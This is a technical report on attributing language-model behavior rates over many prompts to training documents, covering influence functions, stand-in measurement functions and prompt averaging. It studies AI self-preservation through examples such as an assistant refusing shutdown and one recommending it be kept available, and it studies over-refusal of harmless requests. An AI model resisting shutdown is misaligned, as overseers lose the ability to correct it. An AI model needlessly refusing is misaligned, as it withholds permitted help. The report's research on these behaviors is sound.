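# Attributing behavior rates over many prompts to training data

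## What training-data attribution measures

Training-data attribution estimates which training documents made a machine-learning model's behavior more or less likely, and how that behavior would change if developers removed those documents or gave them a different weight. This report deals with large language models, which are neural networks that learn from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on general text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, often conversations with an assistant, to shape how it answers. Both stages adjust the model's parameters (billions of them in larger models) to lower a loss, the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the training text.

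Training-data attribution addresses a counterfactual question, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, framed as how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. The obvious method is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting a document, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for each of a million documents would take a million extra training runs. One run per document would still reveal little, because two runs on identical data already differ through their random seeds. To measure the effect of removing each of just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and needed 2,550 training runs, all on GPT2-small, a tiny model by present standards. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) limited its main retraining checks to models of at most 160 million parameters,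 mainly because of the compute required.

If the training set holds several near-copies of a text, deleting only one of them probably changes nothing, although the copies together matter a great deal. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) therefore distinguishes pointwise influence, the effect of a single example, from group influence, the effect of a set, which can far exceed the sum of its members' separate effects. Most of the methods below estimate pointwise influence, and their users then add up or rank the results.

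### The measurement function and the influence function

Before anyone can attribute a behavior, it has to become a number. The measurement function, written $f(\theta)$, takes the model's parameters $\theta$ and returns the single number whose change one wants to trace to training documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, and their best-known example has a prompt in which a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. In the completion the assistant refuses and expresses a wish to go on existing and learning. Their measurement function is the log-probability of that completion given that prompt:

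$$f(\theta)=\log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt};\theta)$$

The log-probability of a completion is computed by feeding the model the prompt and completion together and summing the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens, each given everything before it. A query is a prompt with its completion.

The influence function, which Koh and Liang took over from robust statistics, estimates how $f$ responds to a change in the training data without any retraining. Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ documents. Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and let the minimum move:

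$$\theta^\star(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)=0$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for the movement of the parameters and applying the chain rule to $f$ yields the influence score:

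$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient, $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^\star)$, is the direction in parameter space that would raise the loss on that document fastest. Training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The inverse curvature matrix $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points, because the parameters move less in directions where the loss on those points rises more steeply. The gradient of the measurement function, $\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)$, then converts the movement into a change in the measured behavior. For a single query, this gradient is the query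 gradient.

A made-up model with two parameters illustrates the effect of curvature. Let the query gradient be $(2,1)$, and let the curvature be 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Document A has the loss gradient $(-2,0)$ and document B has $(0,-2)$. If one ignores curvature, A scores 4 and B scores 2. Including curvature lowers A's score to 0.5, because changing the first parameter would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. B's score stays at 2, so B now ranks above A. Removing a document means setting $\varepsilon=-1/N$, so with a thousand training documents the formula predicts that deleting B would lower $f$ by about 0.002 and that adding a second copy of B would raise it by the same amount.

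From here on, a positive score means that giving the document more weight raises the measured behavior, and a negative score means that it lowers it. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang measure the loss on a test example, so a positive value marks a document that makes the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so removing a positively scored example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Many authors call positively scored documents proponents and negatively scored ones opponents. Neither word implies that the behavior is desirable. For example, the proponents of the shutdown refusal are the texts that make the refusal more likely.

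### Tools for computing the score

The curvature matrix has one row and one column per parameter, so for a billion parameters it has $10^{18}$ entries and is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the curvature's strength along each principal direction the two matrices define. The approximation is fitted once per model. In their experiments, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative solvers and far faster. However, they applied it only to the multilayer-perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and held the attention layers fixed.

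Even if estimating the curvature takes little compute, one still needs a gradient for every candidate document. Calculating these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of their corpus.

Simpler methods drop the curvature. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, TracIn. A gradient step on document $z$ with step size $\eta$ shifts the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)$, and to first order this lowers the loss on a test example by $\eta$ times the dot product of the two loss gradients. TracIn adds up these dot products over every step that used $z$, and in practice approximates the sum with a few saved checkpoints. On a small digit classifier, the first-order estimate of how much each step changed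 the test loss correlated with the true change at 0.978, so the first-order approximation seems sound there. TracIn measures something slightly different from the influence function. It credits each document with its share of the loss reduction that took place during training, so a document can still get credit when the training set contains near-copies of it.

Replaying many checkpoints also takes a lot of compute, and *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that users often keep only the last one. With a single checkpoint, the method reduces to a gradient dot product, which equals (up to a constant) the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of $H$. A few documents have very large gradients, so they score highly against almost anything. Gradient cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both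 vectors, leaving only the angle between them. In the two-parameter example, making document B's gradient ten times longer would raise its dot-product score from 2 to 20 but leave its cosine at 0.45. *Under the Influence* (2026) compares three curvature choices, of which cosine similarity is the simplest, and argues that cosine similarity may be less crude than it looks.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient-based methods with and without curvature correction. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so they knew which documents supported each answer. They then measured the share of those documents that each method placed at the top of its ranking. In the task where the model learned invented functions, EK-FAC recovered 0.70 of the documents when each fact had one document and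 0.45 when each had fifty. TRAK, which also corrects for curvature, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 over the same range. Every other gradient-based method, including dot products and cosines, stayed below 0.35. In a second task, built on invented routing rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Plain keyword matching did well in both tasks. The comparison favors keyword matching because the made-up names in the documents are distinctive strings, and finding the text that states a fact is a different task from predicting the effect of removing it. Still, the results are a reason not to treat any of these methods' scores as a direct measure of causation.

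Many experiments in this field fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, called the adapter. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, $W_0$ has about 151 million entries, while an adapter of rank 2 has about 49,000. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the trainable share can be as small as 0.01%. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. Attribution also takes less compute with LoRA. Fine-tuning documents cannot change the frozen weights, so the gradients in the influence formula need only cover the adapter.

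### A local response in place of exact retraining

The derivation above assumed that training reaches a unique minimum, but neural networks have many equally good minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence scores with leave-one-out retraining and found close agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for neural networks. It split the discrepancy into five parts, three of which accounted for most of it. First, exact retraining starts from a random initialization, whereas the influence function starts from the trained parameters. Second, practical implementations add a damping term $\lambda$ to the curvature matrix so that it can be inverted, and this term holds the parameters near their current values. Third, retraining a model that had not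 converged changes it in ways unrelated to the missing document. The other two parts, the errors from using a straight-line approximation and from solving the matrix equation inexactly, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

On this account the scores are fairly accurate answers to a narrower question, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Start from the trained model, put slightly more or less weight on one document, and let the parameters adjust while a penalty keeps both the parameters and the model's predictions on the training data close to where they were. Grosse and colleagues compute this version, replacing $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature that never has negative values along any direction:

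$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)\approx-\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

They check EK-FAC's accuracy against the local response but don't test whether the local response captures what happens in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganizations of the network.

The prediction is local, so it also fails when too much data is removed. The attribution method in *MAGIC* (2025) makes predictions that correlate almost perfectly with real retraining when about 1% of the training data is removed. The correlation weakens at 20%, because the true effect of removing data departs from the linear prediction. The baselines in the same experiments often had correlations below 0.4.

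A retraining test checks a ranking directly. Researchers score the training documents, remove the highest-ranked ones, train again and measure the behavior in the new model. They compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of documents at random. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, applies this test to a LoRA fine-tune of the open model OLMo-3 7B.

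### From one completion to a tendency

The shutdown query shows the uses and limits of a single log-probability. Grosse and colleagues found that, for an 810-million-parameter model, the top-scoring training sequences shared strings such as "continue existing" with the completion but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One was a passage on Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence came from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew cannot stay, and the second described a man near death in a desert.

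The bishops passage is a correct answer to the question as posed, since giving it more weight plausibly does make those exact words a little more likely. But someone worried about self-preservation in an assistant wants to know which documents make the model inclined to resist shutdown, whatever the wording or prompt. These two questions can have different answers. A document might make one particular refusal more likely by making other refusals less likely, leaving the overall tendency unchanged. Another might make the model slightly more resistant across hundreds of situations without ranking near the top for any one of them.

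The influence formula is not limited to a single completion. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the behavior of interest, $f$, as any differentiable function of the model's weights and gives a sum of losses over a whole test set as an example, so an average over many prompts also qualifies. The difficulty is then in choosing $f$, which means deciding which prompts should count, whose responses to them to use, and what makes a response an instance of the behavior.

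## Defining a disposition as a rate over prompts

Each of these decisions corresponds to one symbol in the definition of a behavior rate. Let $D$ be a distribution over prompts, let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $b(x,y)$ be a judgment that equals 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The behavior rate is then a double expectation:

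$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[b(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The inner expectation, $p_\theta(x)$, is the probability that the model's response to one particular prompt shows the behavior. The outer expectation averages this probability over prompts. A rate of 0.3 can therefore mean that 30% of prompts always produce the behavior and the rest never do, or that every prompt produces it 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by sampling responses and making the rewarded ones more likely, maximizes the same kind of quantity. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) writes its objective in this form, with a 0-or-1 reward in place of $b$.

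The prompt $x$ must contain everything the model reads before it answers, including any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that resemble harmful ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of these questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it, though the model's parameters were the same.

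The judgment $b$ matters about as much. Human annotators found that Llama 2 with its system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6% of the harmless questions. Matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" gave a rate of 48.4%, and using GPT-4 as the judge gave 36%. All three methods ranked the five model configurations in the same order, so a crude judge may be good enough for comparing models even when its rates are wrong.

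### From the disposition to something differentiable

A disposition is a tendency that extends to prompts nobody has written down. The behavior rate measures that tendency on one stated distribution of prompts, and the choice of distribution can change the rate greatly. Prompts drawn at random from ordinary datasets produce very few refusals, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones that still look risky. An early version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 49% of them.

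Nobody can compute the rate exactly, so evaluators estimate it from a finite prompt set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a larger population and splits each score into the question's own mean and zero-mean noise. With $n$ independently drawn prompts and $K$ responses to each, the variance of the estimate $\hat R$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\operatorname{Var}_x\big[p_\theta(x)\big]+\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_\theta(x)(1-p_\theta(x))\big]\Big)$$

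Suppose half the prompts in the population have $p=0.9$ and half have $p=0.1$. With 44 prompts and 10 responses each, the standard error is 0.062. Sampling a thousand responses per prompt would only reduce it to 0.060, whereas doubling the number of prompts would reduce it to 0.044. The formula does not cover the error from hand-written prompts that differ systematically from the population of interest.

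The estimate also can't provide the gradient that the influence formula needs, because it counts judged samples, and a count does not vary smoothly with the parameters. The problem is clearer when the sampling temperature is zero, as in XSTest and OR-Bench. The model then always picks the most probable next token, so each $p_\theta(x)$ is either 0 or 1. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes no response, so the gradient of the rate is zero almost everywhere.

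Researchers therefore attribute a differentiable stand-in for the rate. The resulting ranking of documents can be accurate for the stand-in but inaccurate for the rate. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem with selecting data using the loss on reference answers. Lowering that loss is not the same as raising, for example, the share of generated programs that pass their tests.

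### Refusals, role-play and rare triggers

A refusal rate can be well defined and still measure the wrong thing. If all 450 XSTest questions are pooled into one rate, a model that refused every harmful question and no harmless one would score 44%, and so would a model that refused each question with probability 0.44 regardless of its content. The open model Mistral 7B also scored 44% when given a cautionary system prompt. It fully refused 175 harmful questions and 24 harmless ones, and fully complied with seven harmful ones.

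If one attributes the pooled rate, a document that helps the model recognize a threat and a document that makes it more likely to refuse any prompt containing the word "kill" can both receive positive scores. To separate these effects, one can define one rate on harmful prompts and another on harmless prompts, and attribute each separately. One can also attribute the difference between the two rates, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) already reports the two rates separately, using several benchmarks of harmful requests and XSTest's harmless questions. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) does the same with a newer set of 580 prompts.

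Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. This gives some reason to pool the two rates, since general wariness may be a real disposition. But a correlation across models does not imply that any given training document affects both rates, and someone who wants to reduce needless refusals needs to find the documents that affect only refusals of harmless prompts. Refusal rates also vary among the harmless prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of them overall but 52% of those about the private details of fictional characters.

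With self-preservation, evaluators disagree more about what counts as an instance:

- *Survive at All Costs* (2026) assigns the model a role and a scenario and offers two options. The model has to give the thoughts it would show users and its hidden thoughts, with a choice for each. A judge records 1 if either choice serves to preserve the model.
- *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) has an auditor model converse with the target for up to eight turns, after which a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. In one scenario the target is a university help-desk assistant. Asked repeatedly for a short incident note, it recommends keeping itself available during an account migration, and the judge gives it 8.
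- *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) also uses a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 3 and 4 cover mostly passive signs that resemble ordinary reasoning about finishing a task, while scores from 8 to 10 are for strong, deliberate and potentially deceptive behavior.

The help-desk assistant got its 8 without refusing or deceiving anyone, so equal scores on the two scales can mean different things. An average score also differs from a rate, because the average is 4 whether every transcript scores 4 or two-thirds score 1 and one-third score 10. Turning the scores into a rate requires a threshold, which becomes part of the definition of $b$.

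Role-play and leading questions are another problem, because a model that pleads for its life in a story may only be following instructions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measure emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. In one of their standard questions, they acknowledge that AIs have no feelings or opinions and then ask the model to pretend that it does. Such framing can have a large effect. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and constrained prompts reduced it in most.

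Grouping the prompts by framing and computing a rate for each group seems better than telling the judge to ignore anything said in character, which would require the judge to guess where the character ends. A document that raises the rate of self-preservation only in role-play may be teaching the model to write fiction or follow instructions. If a document also raises the rate on neutral prompts that mention a shutdown, that is better evidence of the tendency people worry about.

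An average rate can also hide a rare trigger. Suppose a phrase occurs in one prompt out of a thousand and produces the behavior 90% of the time, while the behavior never appears without it. The behavior rate is 0.0009, the same as for a model that misbehaves at random about once in every 1,100 responses. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not containing the phrase, in which case neither the estimate nor any gradient computed from those prompts has information about it. The rate on prompts with the phrase is 0.9 and would be a good target, but choosing it requires someone to suspect the trigger already. Cui and colleagues solved a milder version of this problem by deliberately generating borderline prompts. Their method produces enough refusals to study, but the resulting distribution of prompts no longer resembles ordinary use.

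### Three stand-ins

The most direct extension of the single-completion measurement is the mean log-probability of fixed completions. Someone writes or collects a completion $y_i^\ast$ that shows the behavior for each prompt $x_i$, and the measurement function is

$$f_{\text{fixed}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_i^\ast\mid x_i)$$

This requires no sampling and no judge once the completions exist, and it works even for behavior that the model almost never shows. Its weakness becomes visible if one splits the log-probability in two. Let $B$ be the set of all responses to $x$ that show the behavior. Since $y^\ast$ belongs to $B$,

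$$\log\pi_\theta(y^\ast\mid x)=\log p_\theta(x)+\log\pi_\theta(y^\ast\mid x,B)$$

The first term covers whether the model shows the behavior, and the second covers which words it uses when it does. The passage on Anglican bishops plausibly scored high because of the second term. If the model already refuses nearly every time, the first term can barely rise, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the wording.

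Using several completions per prompt weakens this effect. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of stock refusals. If the list covered every possible refusal, the wording term would disappear, but real lists are short. Short phrases also contribute more to the sum, because every extra token lowers a phrase's probability. For comparisons across languages, the paper therefore also takes the best-scoring phrase and divides its log-probability by its length.

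The source of the completions also matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRIFT* for using the model's own responses. When they selected training data with these responses as the target, further training moved the parameters much less than when they used outside reference answers, which suits a method that is only valid near the current parameters. However, they prove that an unfiltered average over the model's own responses has an expected gradient of exactly zero, so one has to select or weight the responses. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if one samples from the current model and keeps only the responses that meet the criterion, the expected gradient is that of $\log p_\theta(x)$, because the wording term averages out.

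A second option is the log-odds of an answer that reveals the behavior. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) chooses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens with which a given model tends to begin its refusals, adds up their probabilities $P_{\mathcal{R}}(x)$ at the first position of the response, and computes

$$\log\frac{P_{\mathcal{R}}(x)}{1-P_{\mathcal{R}}(x)}$$

Computing the log-odds for a prompt takes one pass through the model. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses the probability of a refusal token because estimating the chance of refusal from full responses takes much longer. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adds that the log-odds show small shifts that a yes-or-no refusal rate misses. Forced-choice questions also suit this measurement, with the two options as the two answers. In *Survive at All Costs*, however, the model writes an explanation before it chooses,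 so the log-odds at the point of choice depend on the explanation it sampled.

The first token is not enough to determine whether a response is a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) calls a refusal opening "a propensity, not a guarantee" and therefore also checks a judge's verdict on the response. XSTest contains examples of misleading openings in both directions. GPT-4 said it was sorry about a user's dead hamster and then answered the question, while Llama 2 said it was happy to help and then declined to explain where to buy a can of coke.

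Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using the log-probability of the phrase "I can't" as a proxy. The model refused 62.7% of harmful prompts, but this log-probability was very low even for prompts it did refuse. On harmful prompts, the values from their simple predictor best separated refusal from compliance at a cutoff near −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They also prepended "I can't provide this" to the refusals in their training examples to match the measurement, so some of the influence they found may come from the shared phrase.

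### The score-weighted gradient

The remaining stand-in starts from the behavior rate itself. The judgment $b(x,y)$ does not depend on the parameters, so differentiating $p_\theta(x)$ affects only the probabilities of the responses. Because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)=\sum_y b(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[b(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

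The right-hand side is an average, so one can estimate it by sampling. Reinforcement learning has long used this identity under the name REINFORCE. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the resulting gradient with the one from ordinary fine-tuning. Both are averages of log-probability gradients, but fine-tuning uses reference responses with equal weight, while reinforcement learning uses sampled responses weighted by reward.

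If $b$ were 1 for every response, the sum above would be the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Hence $\mathbb{E}_y[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=0$. It follows, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, that one can subtract from the score any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the sampled response without biasing the estimate. Subtracting the prompt's own mean score gives

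$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(b(x,y)-p_\theta(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

In practice, one samples $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to each prompt, has a judge score them, and uses their average score $\bar b$ in place of the unknown $p_\theta(x)$:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(b_k-\bar b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

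Responses that show the behavior get positive weights, and the others get negative ones. Since $\bar b$ includes each response's own score, the estimate is on average $(K-1)/K$ times the true value, or 0.9 times for ten responses. If $K$ is the same for every prompt, this factor does not affect the ranking of documents.

If all ten responses to a prompt are refusals, centering makes the estimate exactly zero. Without centering, the estimate is the plain average of ten log-probability gradients, which tends to zero only as the number of samples grows. Paulo and colleagues also center a judge's 0-to-9 scores within each question, so that the gradient does not pick up features common to all responses, such as being in English. With enough samples, those features would cancel even without centering. Because the weights are graded scores, the gradient in their method follows the mean score, not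 the share of responses below a threshold. Wang and colleagues' DRIFT method weights correct responses +1 and incorrect ones −1 without centering. The expected direction is the same, but sampling noise remains when all the responses to a prompt agree.

The score-weighted gradient is the only one of these stand-ins whose expected value is proportional to the gradient of the behavior rate. It needs a judge and $K$ sampled responses for every prompt, and it inherits the judge's mistakes. If a judge counts every apology as a refusal, documents that teach the model to apologize will appear to cause refusals.

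### How the stand-ins weight prompts

Let $\ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the behavior on one prompt. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\ell\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_\theta\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\ell$$

All the stand-ins can therefore be written as averages of the same log-odds gradients with different weights. Davis and Recht compare reinforcement-learning algorithms in this way. One of these algorithms, GRPO, divides the centered scores by their standard deviation, which in the idealized case amounts to averaging the arcsine of $\sqrt p$.

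| What one averages over prompts | Weight on the log-odds gradient | At $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (centered scores) | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Arcsine form (scores also divided by their standard deviation) | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability of the behavior | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

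A prompt at $p=0.99$ has about 1/25 the weight of one at $p=0.5$ in the rate, but the two have equal weight in the mean log-odds. The log-probability row describes an average over responses sampled from the model that show the behavior. For a single fixed completion, the gradient also includes a term for its specific wording, which does not shrink as $p$ approaches 1. The log-odds row assumes that the model shows the behavior exactly when it gives the chosen answer.

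The weights can change how documents rank. Take three prompts with $p$ equal to 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01. Document A raises the log-odds on the first prompt by 0.01, document B raises them on the second by 0.1, and document C raises them on the third by 0.1. If we sum the changes in probability over the prompts, A ranks first with 0.0025, and B and C have 0.001 each. If we sum the changes in log-odds, B and C tie for first and A is last. If we sum the changes in log-probability, C ranks first with 0.099, followed by A with 0.005 and B with 0.001.

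Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these transformations to the plain probability, and they doubt that the choice matters much for training. With a single question, every increasing transformation gives the same optimization problem. With many questions, a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would reach $p=1$ on every question with any of them. For attribution, all four rows also give the same ranking when there is only one prompt. With many prompts, however, the weights remain in the result, because attribution takes one gradient at the current parameters without training to the optimum.

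When the rate is near 0 or 1, a few undecided prompts can therefore dominate its gradient. If 99 prompts have $p=0.01$ and one has $p=0.5$, that prompt carries 20% of the total weight. At $p=0.01$, ten sampled responses all receive the same score about 90% of the time, and the prompt then contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. Otherwise, its contribution usually depends on a single unusual response. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) similarly proves that, under mild assumptions, the expected squared size of the gradient from one question in training is greatest at a success rate of 50%.

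The low weight is correct for predicting how a small change in the training data would alter the current rate, because responses to nearly settled prompts would hardly change. It is misleading for explaining why a model went from rarely showing a behavior to usually showing it. Starting from $p=0.01$, an increase of 5 in the log-odds takes the probability to 0.60, while the gradient of the probability predicts a rise of only 0.05. The log-odds are a better guide to such large changes, but they can also give the top ranks to documents whose removal would barely change the rate in a retraining test. For example, lowering the log-odds by 1 from $p=0.99$ reduces the probability by less than two percentage points.

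Where possible, it is easier to avoid extreme rates by choosing a model and prompts for which many responses could go either way. Paulo and colleagues, for example, sampled from the fine-tuned model, whose misalignment rate was above 40%, rather than the original, which gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.

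## Why an average over prompts needs only one influence computation

A set of 500 prompts has 500 query gradients, whichever proxy for the behavior rate we use. Ranking documents by their effect on the proxy's average over those prompts still takes only one influence computation, because the influence score is linear in the query gradient.

Let $f_i$ be the measurement on query $i$, let $q_i=\nabla_\theta f_i(\theta)$ be its query gradient, and let $n$ be the number of queries. With the score-weighted gradient, a query is a prompt together with all $K$ of its sampled responses, and $q_i$ is the estimate $\hat g(x_i)$. The measurement function for the whole prompt set is the average, and its gradient is the mean query gradient:

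$$\bar f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i(\theta)\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\nabla_\theta\bar f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=\bar q$$

Putting $\bar q$ into the influence formula and multiplying out the sum gives

$$\mathcal{I}_{\bar f}(z)=-\,\bar q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\,q_i^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)\Big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{I}_{f_i}(z)$$

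The right-hand side averages the results of $n$ separate influence computations, while the left-hand side needs only one. To compute the left-hand side, one averages the query gradients, multiplies the average once by the inverse curvature matrix to get a vector $v$, and goes through the training data once, taking the dot product of $-v$ with each document's gradient.

Averaging adds no further approximation. Retraining the model without document $z$ would also change the average measurement by the average of the changes on the individual prompts. The errors in the average come from the local, first-order estimates for each prompt. The influence on the average equals the average of the influences for any curvature matrix, including EK-FAC and the identity matrix, provided that every query uses the same one. TracIn needs one mean query gradient per checkpoint. The formula is also linear in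 the document's gradient, so the score for a group of documents is the sum of their individual scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has four parameters and the curvature matrix is the identity. Each score is then the dot product of a query gradient and $-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, the direction of parameter change that most quickly lowers the loss on training document $z$. Three refusal prompts have the query gradients $(1,3,0,0)$, $(1,0,3,0)$ and $(1,0,0,3)$. The first parameter affects refusal on all three prompts, while each of the others affects it more strongly, but on only one prompt. The three middle columns below form the attribution matrix, which has one row per training document and one column per query.

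| Document | Favored parameter change | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Row mean | Product with $(1,1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(2,0,0,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | $(0,1,0,0)$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | $(0,2,-2,0)$ | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | $(0,0,0,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For example, document C scores $3\times 2=6$ on the first prompt and $3\times(-2)=-6$ on the second. The mean query gradient is $(1,1,1,1)$, so the product in the last column is the sum of the document's four coordinates. That column matches the row mean for every document, and computing it takes four dot products instead of twelve.

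*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that supports this shortcut by letting users average or sum their queries, an option taken from LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data. In one case study, Quirke and colleagues averaged the query over a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions and used it to score individual training tokens of a 7-billion-parameter model. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The questions test knowledge rather than a disposition, but the result shows that an averaged query can find text that matters for a whole prompt set.

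### Which ways of combining prompts reduce to one gradient

An increasing function $h$ of the mean, such as the log-odds of the overall refusal rate, also needs only one influence computation. By the chain rule, the gradient of $h(\bar f)$ is $h'(\bar f)\,\bar q$. The factor $h'(\bar f)$ is the same positive number for every document, so the ranking of documents is the same as for the mean. But transforming each prompt's probability before averaging can change the ranking.

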